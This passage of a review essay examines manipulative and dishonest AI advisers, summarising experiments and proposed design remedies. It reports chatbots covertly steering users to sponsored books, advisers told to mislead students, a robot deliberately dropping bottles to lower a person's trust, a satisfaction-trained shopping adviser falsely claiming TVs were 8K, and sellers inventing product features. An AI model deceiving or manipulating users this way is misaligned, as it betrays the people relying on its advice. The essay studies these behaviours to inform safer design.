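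OpenAI had extended advertising in ChatGPT to 31 European markets the month before. The audit gives no evidence that the advertising affects the advice. But on the view that speakers owe honesty to people whose trust they have invited, advertisers' influence would be harder for a developer to excuse in an assistant that talks like a friend with an opinion than in one that lists options, because the first invites more trust.

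### Choosing a book

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested whether 2,012 American e-book readers noticed biased advice. Each participant chose one book from a catalogue of about 5,500, expecting to receive it. A computer had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing blindly would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

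Some participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. The others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The chatbot either placed sponsored books first and described them neutrally, or was told to persuade people to choose them. In one version of the persuasion, participants were warned beforehand and saw "Sponsored" labels. In another, the chatbot was told to hide what it was doing.

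Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Each participant's detection score was the share of the books they named that were actually sponsored, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. Participants could also swap their book for $1, and they made that choice again after the researchers explained the experiment.

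| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points (not significant) |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot that persuades | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Chatbot that persuades, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
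| Chatbot that persuades and hides it | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

Talking to a chatbot made little difference by itself. Telling the chatbot to persuade had a large effect, which was similar for all five models. Only 22% of people who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, and only 15% of those whose chatbot hid its aim. Those who did notice could usually tell which books it was promoting, so the difficulty was in suspecting bias at all.

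The chatbots praised sponsored books lavishly and fitted the praise to what readers had said about themselves. But the best predictors of success were tactics used on the other books, such as adding small warnings or describing them flatly. Salvi and colleagues did not control which tactics the models used, so the link may not be causal. If it is, it would help explain why so few people noticed, because readers can recognise a sales pitch for one book more easily than a lack of enthusiasm about another.

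About a third of participants in each group kept their book when first offered the dollar, with no significant difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had created genuine conviction. That conclusion is generous, because most people in every group cared so little about their choice that they preferred a dollar to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40.

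The experiment was also unlikely to reveal much harm. The computer picked the sponsored books at random, so they were on average as good as the rest. Someone who objects to misleading advice only when it leaves people worse off will find little to object to here, and may even see a benefit, since people enjoyed using the chatbots more than the search page. But anyone who thinks an adviser owes loyalty will still object, because the chatbot put the sponsor's interests ahead of the reader's.

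After the explanation, the share of people who kept their book fell by about five points in the persuasion groups. Roughly one in seven of those who had kept it now gave it up, even though the book was the same. They may have resented how the chatbot had got them to choose it, which would support the view that manipulation wrongs people even when it does them no harm. Or they may have stopped believing the chatbot's praise of the book, which a consequentialist can explain just as easily.

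Most of those who had kept their book kept it again, but on Korsgaard's view such approval comes too late to count as consent.

### Why the labels did so little

With labels and a warning, the share of people choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. The margins of error allow for a real reduction of up to about 12 points. The comparison is also imperfect because the labelled version ran two weeks after the unlabelled one. Even a 12-point reduction would leave about half of people choosing a sponsored book, when only a fifth of the books were sponsored.

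Salvi and colleagues suspect that people noticed the label but didn't connect it to what the chatbot was telling them. A label shows which book someone has paid to promote, but not that the chatbot is talking down the others. The models also sometimes presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality.

Economic models of biased advice suggest another reason disclosure may not protect people. A listener who knows the size of an adviser's bias can correct for it, but she can learn only the direction of the bias from a "Sponsored" label. The airline customer can at least compare two prices, while a reader has no way to work out how much to discount a chatbot's praise for a novel.

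These results are a problem for the view that manipulation is hidden influence. If the labels revealed the influence, then on this view the labelled chatbot was not manipulating anyone, even though it changed almost as many choices as the unlabelled one. Susser and colleagues could reply that the influence was still hidden, because most people did not recognise how the chatbot was influencing them. That seems right, but it means that a company can't stop manipulating people merely by announcing that it has sponsors, because people also have to be able to recognise how the chatbot is influencing them.

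Ethical views differ more sharply on the chatbot that hid its aim. It had to hold back to stay unnoticed, so it persuaded fewer people than the open one. It behaved worse than the open chatbot if secrecy is what makes influence wrong, but better if what matters is how many people end up with something they would not otherwise have chosen.

The labelled group also gave up their books after the explanation at the same rate as the other persuasion groups. If they had learned everything that mattered from the label, the explanation should have changed few minds. These participants apparently did not know enough to have agreed to the influence in Korsgaard's sense. A user who continues after seeing a notice about sponsored content has therefore agreed to less than the company may assume.

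Disclosure can also backfire. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people who knew about a bias gave the biased advice too much weight, or felt more pressure to follow advice they distrusted. For example, a patient whose doctor mentions a payment from a drug company may feel that refusing the drug would amount to accusing the doctor. That pressure may be weaker with a chatbot, because few people worry about offending software. But an admission can also make an adviser look honest, and this effect seems more likely to carry over to chatbots. The fee-seeking agent in the model by Arghal and colleagues relied on it when it admitted it would probably fail.

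### Manipulative phrases and actual influence

If people can't spot manipulation, auditors might look for it by searching a model's replies for manipulative language. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine Google DeepMind experiments that tested how well such language predicts influence. The 10,101 participants, from Britain, the United States and India, considered a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or compared two invented food supplements. They gave their opinion before and after discussing the subject with Gemini 3 Pro. A comparison group read cards that also argued for one side.

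The model always had a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy. For some participants, it was also told to use particular manipulative cues, including appeals to fear and guilt. For others, it was given the goal without the cues and told not to deceive or invent anything. In the policy discussions, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one cue when it had been told to use them, and 8.8% when it had not.

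Using more than three times as many cues did not reliably give the model more influence. In the policy experiments, the version told to use cues and the version given only the goal both changed more minds than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two versions. The same was true of most measures in the finance experiments, where the model had the most influence. In the health experiments, the version told to use cues reversed more people's opinions than the goal-only version did. The goal-only version was worse than the cards at strengthening opinions people already held.

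People changed their minds less often in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often where it attacked the other side or cast doubt on the person's surroundings. The model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting, so this does not prove that frightening people fails. With so many cues and outcomes, some of the links could also be due to chance.

A consequentialist can't use the number of manipulative phrases to measure harm, since the two aren't correlated. Someone who thinks manipulation is wrong in itself would still object to an appeal to guilt that changes nobody's mind. If manipulation is understood as hidden influence, the main problem is that every participant who talked to the model was unaware of its goal. When the model was given only the goal, a search for manipulative phrases would have found nothing in more than nine in ten replies,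 even though all of them were written to serve that goal.

The experiments can't show how much of the influence was manipulative, because the model also gave people ordinary arguments, and a conversation may explain things better than a card. Answers from participants in India also differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so results from American book buyers may not hold elsewhere.

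The stakes in these experiments were small because researchers can't ethically let a chatbot put people's savings at risk. Participants in the DeepMind experiments risked a bonus of a few dollars at most, and those in the book experiment chose a single cheap product in about eleven minutes. People may be more careful with larger sums, in which case the experiments exaggerate the danger. But the experiments could also understate it, because a real adviser may have known someone for months and learned what worries them, and a real advertiser would aim its product at the people most likely to want it. Experiments with small stakes can show that a kind of influence exists and that people often miss it, but they can't show how many people would lose something important.

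### Learning from experience that an adviser is wrong

People might not need labels or auditors if they could learn from an adviser's record. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examined this with students. They answered tricky questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser. The researchers chose which answer the adviser would defend and told it to argue as persuasively as possible. In one experiment, it was either right about all of the first four questions or wrong about all of them. On the fifth, it always argued for a wrong answer with students who were on average 95% sure of the right one. The table shows how often it changed their minds.

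| | Adviser right four times before | Adviser wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answer each time | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not learn the correct answer | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, the adviser's record greatly affected how often students followed it. Without feedback, they followed the adviser 48% of the time if it had always been wrong and 38% if it had always been right, a gap that could be chance. Trust was high from the start, rather than building up as the adviser proved itself, and fell only when students found out about mistakes.

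Sobel's model of credibility assumes that people find out afterwards whether the advice they got was accurate. People who ask about a diet or a career move rarely do, because many other things affect the outcome. A dishonest adviser on such subjects hardly needs to build a reputation, because people trust it from the start.

The study also gives some evidence about whether people behave like the contrary partner that the reconnaissance robot's misleading advice depends on. In another experiment, students who were unsure of their answer talked to an adviser that they knew had been wrong four times in a row, and it still persuaded 61% of them. About 40% would have switched by chance if they had ignored it, and fewer if they had been contrary. A robot that planned for a contrary partner would have misled most of these students. However, people may react differently to a bare recommendation from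 a machine than to a conversation.

Even students who realised that the adviser was often wrong could not tell why. It had been instructed to mislead them, but they rated honest error and deliberate misleading as about equally likely (5.7 and 5.9 on a seven-point scale). As Baier warned, abuse of trust can pass for an honest mistake. The difference matters to a user deciding what to do next, because an adviser that makes honest mistakes about physics may be sound on other subjects, but one with another aim could mislead her on any subject where doing so serves that aim.

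### Showing people the tactics as they happen

Smith and colleagues tested a much fuller disclosure than a label. They had 488 people ask for advice from a chatbot with a hidden, harmful goal, such as pushing someone who asked about money towards risky decisions. About half used an interface called DISARM, which warned them after the chatbot's third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a tag under each manipulative reply named the kind of pressure. Users could open the reply to see the manipulative phrase, how it might be influencing them and what hidden goal it might serve.

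People without the interface moved an average of 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal on a 100-point scale, compared with 3.3 points for people with it. Those with the interface also thought the chatbot less ethical and less reliable, although their intention to follow its advice fell less than their opinion of it did.

This effect is far larger than that of the "Sponsored" labels, possibly for several reasons. DISARM points out the persuasive wording and explains its purpose. The hidden goals were also harmful, whereas a sponsored book may be good, so readers had less reason to resist the sponsored recommendations. Finally, Smith and colleagues measured what people said they believed, and someone who has just learned of an attempt to manipulate them may not want to admit that it worked.

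Everyone in the experiment talked to a manipulative chatbot, so it didn't test how people treat sound advice that carries the same warnings. The interface may have made them more discerning or only more suspicious. If users came to distrust every flagged reply, a false alarm could turn them against good medical advice, and the interface would have replaced misuse with disuse, in Lee and See's terms.

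The larger obstacle is detecting the tactics. The chatbot chose a tactic and a goal before writing each reply, and DISARM displayed those choices rather than detecting them from the conversation. When two of the researchers tried to identify the tactics in 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed with each other only moderately, and a language model's labels matched theirs barely more often than chance would predict. If people looking for manipulation can't reliably find it, ordinary users can't be expected to. For now, an interface like this works only if the chatbot's operator discloses the chatbot's plans, which a company with something to hide has no reason to do voluntarily.

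## Changing the adviser's objective so that honesty pays

Labels, warnings and carefully worded requests leave the adviser's goal unchanged. A designer can instead change the goal so that misleading people is no longer the best way to reach it. The researchers who built the reconnaissance simulation proposed the simplest such change and measured its downside.

### A bonus for gaining trust

Guo and colleagues call their remedy a trust-seeking reward. The robot keeps its usual score for injuries and time, and at site k it also earns a bonus if its recommendation fits what the human finds inside:

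bonus at site k = 80 ÷ (1 + e^(0.5k))

The bonus is worth about 30 points at the first site, 6 at the fifth and 0.04 at the fifteenth, which is the last. This gives the robot a strong incentive to build trust early and lets it focus on the task later.

Suppose a site has a 90% chance of a threat. Honest advice earns the bonus nine times in ten and false advice one time in ten, so at the first site the bonus makes honesty worth about 24 extra points. The gain from misleading a contrary partner is (1 − 2t) × 39.7 points when trust is t. If we count only the current site, honesty therefore scores higher unless trust is below about 0.2. This threshold rises to 0.44 by the fifth site, and at the last site it is within a thousandth of one half, the threshold without any bonus.

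The table gives averages over 10,000 simulated missions with an accurate scanner. In every row, the robot plans for a partner who does the opposite of advice they distrust.

| Trust at the start | What the partner really does with distrusted advice | Points lost, without and with the bonus | Final trust, without and with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | Does the opposite | 768 → 833 | 0.22 → 0.35 |
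| 0.67 | Does the opposite | 798 → 801 | 0.60 → 0.63 |
| 0.33 | Ignores it | 809 → 763 | 0.22 → 0.35 |
| 0.67 | Ignores it | 716 → 698 | 0.60 → 0.63 |

The bonus lowers the score by only 3 points with a contrary partner who starts out trusting, because the robot was mostly honest with such a partner anyway. If the contrary partner starts out distrustful, the score falls by 65 points and trust ends hardly higher than it began. The bonus seems to shrink too fast to raise trust further. Again judging each site on its own, honest advice is the better choice at the first two sites when trust is 0.33 and the chance of a threat is 90%. At the third site it is better only if trust has risen by then, and one early recommendation that proves wrong through bad luck is enough to prevent that.

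Guo and colleagues found that the robot again manipulates a distrustful partner at the last site by reversing its advice, because it has no further use for trust and the bonus is almost nothing. If the site had a 90% chance of a threat and the partner had no trust at all, the final bonus would have to be about 50 points to keep the robot honest.

In the last two rows of the table, the bonus helps a robot that has misjudged its partner. But a designer who doubts that people are contrary can more simply have the robot plan for a partner who ignores distrusted advice, which makes the robot always honest. If trust starts low and both kinds of partner are equally likely, the average loss is about 789 points for the misleading plan, 795 for the honest plan and 798 for the plan with the bonus. At other odds, too, one of the two plans without the bonus always loses fewer points than the plan with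 it.

The bonus therefore has to be justified by harm that the task score omits, such as a partner discovering the trick and no longer using the robot. A consequentialist can welcome the bonus as a correction for that omission, since it makes trust one more good to weigh against time and injuries. But Guo and colleagues did not estimate the omitted harm, so the size of the bonus isn't based on it.

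### Capping the cost of trust

A later method lets the designer start from the largest loss they would accept. Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, assign a value Φ to each state of the partner's experience with the robot. After each site they pay the robot γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state), where γ is 0.9, the weight the robot gives to a point at the next site compared with a point now. Over a mission of N sites, discounted in the same way, the values in the middle cancel and the payments add up to

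γ^N Φ(final state) − Φ(first state).

The total extra reward depends only on where the partner's experience starts and ends, so a robot can't gain by destroying trust and then rebuilding it. The designer picks a maximum loss, ε, and keeps the values of all possible final states within ε/γ^N of each other. The extra reward can then never make the robot give up more than ε task points.

With a cap of 30 points and 15 sites, a right recommendation is worth about 8.7 points more than a wrong one, even at the last site. But if the last site has a 6% chance of a threat, the robot still reverses its advice when trust is below about 0.4. A cap of 300 points would make it honest there at any level of trust, but the discounted loss over the whole mission is only about 400 points, so a guarantee of that size is weak. In the simulations by Guo and colleagues, a cap of 300 made the robot honest in most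 situations, and the actual loss stayed within the cap.

They also noticed that, because the payments reward improvement, a robot with a large cap scores best when its partner initially distrusts it. A company that compared its advisers by this score would rank highest those whose customers were initially the most suspicious.

### When trust and accuracy come apart

Both versions of the bonus reward the robot when its advice matches the facts, without measuring anyone's trust. This makes no difference in the simulations, because trust there responds only to accuracy.

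Even a reward for accuracy can go wrong when one mistake is much worse than the other. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) simulated a similar mission in which the human could send an armoured robot in first. Suppose the human gives injury a weight of 0.9 and time a weight of 0.1. In the paper's model, sending the armoured robot always loses 1 point, while going in without it loses 9 points if there is a threat. At a site with a 20% chance of a threat, going in without it loses 1.8 points on average, so the right advice is to send it. But four times in five the human will find no threat and think the advice was poor. In the simulation, trust could end up very low even when the human and the advising robot were equally cautious, because the human judged the advice by its outcome instead of the odds.

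A bonus that depends on outcomes would push this robot to give the advice most likely to turn out right, which is to leave the armour behind. A medical chatbot with the same bonus would tell patients with a 10% chance of cancer that they don't have it. A better test of advice is whether it was right given the evidence at the time, although an outsider can check that only if the adviser records its evidence.

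Bhat and colleagues also built a robot that inferred from its partner's choices how much the partner cared about injury and time, and then adopted those weights. In an experiment with people, this built more trust than keeping the weights fixed when the robot had started with a poor guess. This design is closest to the loyalty view because it replaces the designers' priorities with those of the person relying on the advice. However, the robot can still mislead a contrary partner, because a false recommendation may help it achieve exactly what that partner wants.

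The larger danger is that people can trust an adviser for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Jones and colleagues found that, without feedback, students kept trusting models that were always wrong, and that a model with a mixed record persuaded them more often than a human adviser with a good one. If a company rewarded its adviser for the trust users express, it would encourage the manipulation it meant to prevent, because flattery and false confidence would earn the reward as easily as good advice.

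### Rating advice after the outcome

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) show this happening with language models and propose a remedy. They trained small models to advise shoppers, who were played by a larger language model. The adviser could see the features of three products, but the shopper could learn about them only by asking. A shopper scored −1 for buying a product without the feature they needed and 0 for buying nothing. Otherwise, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when the cheapest suitable television cost $400 scored 0.8.

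When shoppers rated the adviser at the end of the conversation, their satisfaction rose during training, but their true score fell below zero, meaning that on average they would have done better to buy nothing. One adviser told a shopper who wanted an 8K television that two of the three sets were 8K, when none were.

The remedy was to have the shopper rate the adviser only after making a decision and seeing a simulation of whether the product met their needs. With this change, satisfaction and true scores rose together. The simulated outcome need not be perfectly accurate, but it must be independent of what the adviser said, so that the adviser gains nothing by raising false hopes. Liang and colleagues found the same pattern with restaurants and university courses, and the shopping advisers also did better on general tests of truthfulness. In an online study, human participants got better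 results from the advisers trained this way and were more satisfied with them.

The same change might have helped the booking assistant that Williams and colleagues trained, since few customers would give a thumbs-up to a false confirmation after reaching the airport and finding they had no booking. It also doesn't reduce performance for the user, because the task is to help them make a good purchase. A company that cares mainly about how people feel when they close the chat may still see it as a loss.

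Rating advice in hindsight has two weaknesses as a guard against manipulation. First, a shopper who overpays and never learns of a cheaper television may stay satisfied, and the method worked best when the simulation told shoppers everything about their options. Second, it rewards good results whether or not the adviser was truthful. An adviser that lies to steer someone to the right television will get an excellent rating. A consequentialist would accept this, but someone who thinks the lie wrongs the shopper anyway would not.

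### Aiming for the right amount of trust

If more trust isn't always better, a designer could aim for trust that matches what the system can do. Mirsky and colleagues suggest judging success by whether people delegate, check and intervene at the right times. With the 2023 method by Guo and colleagues, the designer can already reward the robot for moving trust towards a chosen level, whether trust starts above or below it.

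Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, studied a robot arm that clears a table of three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. The human can let it work or step in and take the object, and the robot has to infer the human's trust from these actions. When the robot was capable of moving everything, its best plan was to start with the bottles, which matter little if dropped, and leave the glass until the human trusted it more. In an online experiment, people stepped in to take the glass 31% less often than with a robot that ignored trust. In an experiment with 20 people and a real arm, they did so 71% less often. This is the favourable case for trust-aware planning, because the robot raises trust by truthfully showing what it can do.

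The researchers then supposed that the robot would break the glass nine times in ten. Breaking the glass loses 9 points and moving it successfully earns 3, so letting the robot try loses 7.8 points on average, and the human should step in. The robot planned to reach for the can first. If the human did nothing, the robot concluded that the human trusted it too much and dropped the bottles on purpose, so that the human would stop it when it came to the glass. Each bottle was worth only 0.3 points in this version, so dropping all three is worthwhile if it makes the human even 12 percentage points more likely to save the glass.

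In simulations based on people's earlier behaviour, this plan scored −1.36 on average, compared with −1.65 for a robot that tried to maximise trust, so calibration improved performance. The human also ended up with a suitable opinion of the robot's chances with the glass. But they formed it because the robot pretended to be clumsy, and they now underestimate how well it handles bottles. Noggle would call this manipulation, since the robot puts someone into a faulty state to bring them to a good one. Consequentialists may approve of the result, but even they should ask whether telling the truth would have worked. Chen and colleagues explain that the arm could not speak. An adviser that can use language doesn't have that excuse, because it can tell the user that it often breaks glasses.

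The target is therefore sound only if the designer also restricts how the adviser may reach it. *Getting to Know One Another*, a robotics paper from 2020, gives some reason to think that open methods can work. It reports better team performance and more trust when human and robot corrected their beliefs about each other's intentions and abilities. A single target for everyone would also be too crude. According to *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), suitable trust in a language model depends on factors such as the user's knowledge of the subject and what is at stake. For example, a pharmacist and a parent should not rely equally on the same answer about a dose.

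### Removing the reason to influence people

Another approach keeps the goal but stops the adviser from pursuing it through certain effects on people. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call part of the world delicate if it is hard to write a good reward for and easy to manipulate, giving a person's political beliefs as an example. Their method scores each action as though it had no effect on the delicate part.

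They illustrate it with a robot whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path would earn 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the robot could push them into the river. An ordinary planner pushes the person in and collects 10 points. A planner with a path-specific objective treats the person's position as delicate, so it calculates as if the person will stay on the path whatever the robot does. Pushing then gains nothing, and the robot takes the long path. It earns 9 points fewer than the ordinary planner, as the designers intended, because they care about things the points don't measure. If the person falls in by accident, though, the robot takes the short path.

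We can apply the same method to the reconnaissance robot by treating its partner's trust as delicate, so that the robot chooses its advice as if trust would stay at its current level. Bad advice then no longer has any advantage when trust is exactly one half, and honest advice is strictly better when trust is higher. The robot would stop giving bad advice to create distrust, but it would still exploit existing distrust. It would mislead a partner whose trust is already 0.3, just as the other robot takes the short path once the person is in the river.

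A designer can't solve this by declaring the partner's whole mind delicate. An adviser affects the world only through what people think and do, so if it had to calculate as though its words changed nothing, every recommendation would get the same score. Someone has to decide which effects on a person are legitimate for advice to have, and philosophers of manipulation disagree about that.

Removing the robot's incentive to lower its partner's trust also doesn't stop that trust from falling. At dangerous sites, the robot's false recommendations to its distrustful partner will mostly prove wrong, so trust will keep falling. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say their method is safe only where unintended side effects are unlikely to do harm. They tested it on a simulated service that recommends articles to users who become more interested in whatever they see. The method slowed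 the drift in users' tastes with little loss of accuracy, but even recommendations chosen at random caused some drift.

This design reflects the view that manipulation wrongs people, specifically the version that puts most weight on intention. Under Ward and colleagues' test, the altered robot doesn't intend to lower its partner's trust, because it ignores that effect when choosing its advice. A consequentialist will see less merit in the design, because the partner's trust may fall just as far.

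### Penalising the change itself

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) respond to that weakness by measuring how much a system changes people. They also studied a recommender, which can raise engagement by giving its users tastes that are easier to satisfy. Their method learns from past data how preferences develop, then scores each recommendation against three sets of preferences: the user's current ones, their initial ones, and those they would have developed if shown random items. The new objective adds up the three scores. The table compares two systems that plan for the long term.

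| How well the recommendations suit | Ordinary objective | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The user's current preferences (engagement) | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| The preferences they began with | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| The preferences they would have developed anyway | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Total | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The ordinary system had changed its users so much that their earlier selves would have disliked what they now enjoyed. The new system was trained to maximise the total, so the rise in that total is less informative than the loss of about 30% in engagement. The penalty worked almost as well when the system trained on a learned model of users, with a total of 15.52. However, all the users were simulated, and their tastes had only one dimension, whereas real tastes are much more complicated.

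A penalty on change also penalises changes for the better. Carroll and colleagues accept this and describe their approach as cautious, but the objection is more serious for an adviser than for a video recommender, because advice is meant to change minds. A medical chatbot that persuades a smoker to quit, for example, has greatly changed that person's preferences. A fairer baseline would be what the person would think after hearing the evidence presented honestly. In the robot's case, a designer could penalise any gap between the partner's trust and the trust an honest robot would have earned.

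The design gives weight to a person's own earlier standards, which fits the concern for autonomy, but a large enough gain in engagement can still outweigh those standards.

### Honesty as a rule

Unlike a penalty, a constraint allows no exceptions, however large the gain. If the reconnaissance robot had to recommend whatever its scan supported, the team would lose 110 more points with a contrary partner who starts out distrustful, and no extra points with a partner who ignores distrusted advice. A constraint suits people who think that manipulation is always wrong, or that an adviser owes candour to whoever relies on it.

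People who think the wrong of misleading someone can be outweighed may prefer a large penalty to a strict rule. With a 20-point penalty for each false recommendation, the robot would tell the truth about a site with a 90% chance of a threat when trust is 0.3, because lying gains 16 points before the penalty, but it would still lie when trust is 0.2, because lying gains 24. The designer would have to justify the 20-point penalty to the people the robot advises.

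Planning software can limit its explanations to corrections that match its own model of the task. The planner in the earthquake example, which explains a detour by correcting a teammate's map, follows such a rule unless a programmer removes it. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) states the rule for any model of a task. A correction may add a fact to the human's model only if the planner's model contains it, and may remove a fact only if the planner's model lacks it. The planner can still choose among the explanations that the rule allows, and it can still give a false one if its own model is wrong.

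The rule still allows explanations that are true but selective. In one example, a robot has to tuck in its arm and lower its body before it moves, or it may topple over. Tucking the arm lowers the body automatically. A human who knows none of this asks why the robot tucks its arm before carrying a block across the room. The shortest sufficient answer is that it has to tuck its arm to move. If the human then learns that the robot must also lower its body, the plan looks faulty, because nobody has told them that tucking the arm does this.

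Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a stricter kind of explanation, which no further true fact could overturn. It is usually longer and harder to absorb, but it would be valuable in commercial advice. An assistant could truthfully explain a mortgage recommendation by saying that the bank charges the lowest fee, while leaving out its high interest rate. That explanation fails the stricter test because the recommendation would no longer seem justified once the customer learned the rate. The two models can also differ in their goals, so if the assistant recommended the mortgage to earn a commission, an explanation that passes this test would have to mention the commission.

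The designer has to impose such a rule deliberately. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) point out in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* that a system can use its model of a person's beliefs to lie as well as to explain itself. They call for systems that aim to benefit people and don't use such models to harm them, but they are unsure whether AI should tell white lies. Aiming to benefit people doesn't settle that question, since a white lie is meant to be beneficial.

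### When an instruction is not enough

A language model doesn't choose what to say from a list of permitted facts, so operators usually just ask it to be honest. This works poorly when the model's goal favours dishonesty, as the tests in *Truthful AI Advisors* showed. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models write product listings in a simulated marketplace. When competing for sales, the models invented product features at rates of 63% to 80%, despite an instruction to be honest.

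The marketplace can't check each claim, because only the seller knows the product. It does see complaints, so Yang and colleagues used those to lower a dishonest seller's reputation, and with it the seller's later sales:

loss of reputation = c × (1 + 3.6r) × (complaint rate − 0.075)

Here c sets the severity of the loss and r is the seller's current reputation, from 0 to 1. There is no loss if the complaint rate is below 7.5%, so that honest sellers aren't penalised when satisfied customers sometimes complain by mistake. For the same excess of complaints, the factor containing r makes the loss 4.6 times as large for a top-rated seller as for one with no reputation. The researchers included this factor because they assumed that buyers question a trusted seller less and so complain less often when it misleads them.

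The models invented far fewer features when the penalty applied and they received a short note after each fall in reputation, with an instruction to reconsider what might have caused it. Models whose reputation the researchers kept high continued to invent features. The penalty therefore produced honesty out of self-interest, which lasts only while lying is penalised. This may be enough for a consequentialist. On the loyalty view, it is acceptable in a seller, from whom buyers expect some self-interest, but falls short of what an adviser owes.

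The mechanism also depends on buyers finding out that they were misled. Someone who buys a shampoo with a false "organic" label may never notice anything to complain about, and neither may someone who follows much of the misleading advice about health or savings. As in Sobel's model of credibility, a seller may also wait to lie until a sale is large enough to be worth the lost reputation.

All these designs need a company or marketplace willing to adopt them, and some reduce the engagement or sales that fund the adviser. *Learning with Conflicts of Interest* (2026) instead assumes that the provider won't restrain itself, and offers users algorithms to protect themselves by choosing what information to reveal to a system that is learning from them. The method assumes that users know how likely the provider is to prefer each possible training outcome, which few real users could estimate. A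 provider could also use the same mathematics to work out how to offset its users' choices.

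## What company rules and laws require of AI advice

Redesigning an adviser so that honesty pays helps only if its maker chooses to do it. The leading developers have published rules on honesty and manipulation, and European and American law restricts some of what they and their operators may do. Three pieces of advice help to compare these rules:

- A booking assistant recommends a €400 flight over a similar one at €200, without mentioning that the airline pays the site a commission.
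- A rescue robot tells a badly hurt and frightened victim that the injury is minor, so that the victim will keep still.
- A mortgage assistant truthfully tells a borrower that one bank charges the lowest fee, but leaves out the bank's high interest rate.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI publishes its rules in a document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the latest version on 29 October 2026. That version has five headings: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises honesty as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.

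Each rule in OpenAI's Model Spec has a rank that determines who can override it. In the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025), "root" rules rank highest, and nobody can override them. Next are rules that only OpenAI can change, followed by instructions from developers (usually the operators), instructions from users, and guidelines that even hints from the context can override. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found this ranking essentially unchanged.

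OpenAI's "red lines" apply to every use of its models, and the company left them unchanged in 2026. One forbids "targeted or scaled" manipulation and the undermining of human autonomy. It is unclear whether a booking site crosses this line by giving every customer the same slanted advice.

The rule against lying ranks much lower. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists it among the user-level rules of the February 2025 version. It prohibits false statements, including white lies that flatter the user, and deliberately withholding important facts. But users and operators can explicitly override a user-level rule. Letting users do so makes sense, because a rehabilitation patient who asks a coach to exaggerate her progress has consented to it. An operator's override is harder to defend because, as OpenAI acknowledges, users may not know that the operator has given any instructions.

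Other rules limit this freedom. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) set out a rule against steering users with an agenda, and according to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*, developers may not have the model pretend to be neutral while pushing an agenda. An operator can therefore deploy a model that sells openly, but not one that sells while posing as an independent adviser. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company added a section called "No other objectives" to the Model Spec in September 2025, which bars the model from pursuing goals that nobody with authority has given it. That would cover a model that started promoting OpenAI's products unprompted, but not the booking assistant, whose operator told it to favour the sponsor.

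OpenAI holds its own products to a higher standard. It promises that customisation in ChatGPT will never override any rule above the level of a guideline, which would include the rule against lying. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), it also pledges to optimise answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue. It encourages operators to follow the same principles but doesn't require them to. It gives operators broad latitude partly because it expects those who restrict users too much to lose out to competitors. Customers may well leave an assistant that keeps refusing to help, but they can't leave over a bias they haven't noticed, and most participants in the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues didn't notice any.

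The 2026 version also addresses well-meant deception. It warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because this replaces the person's judgement with the model's. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may point out that she might regret it, but it should not treat its prediction that she will regret it as her decision not to send it. Korsgaard objects to paternalistic lies for much the same reason.

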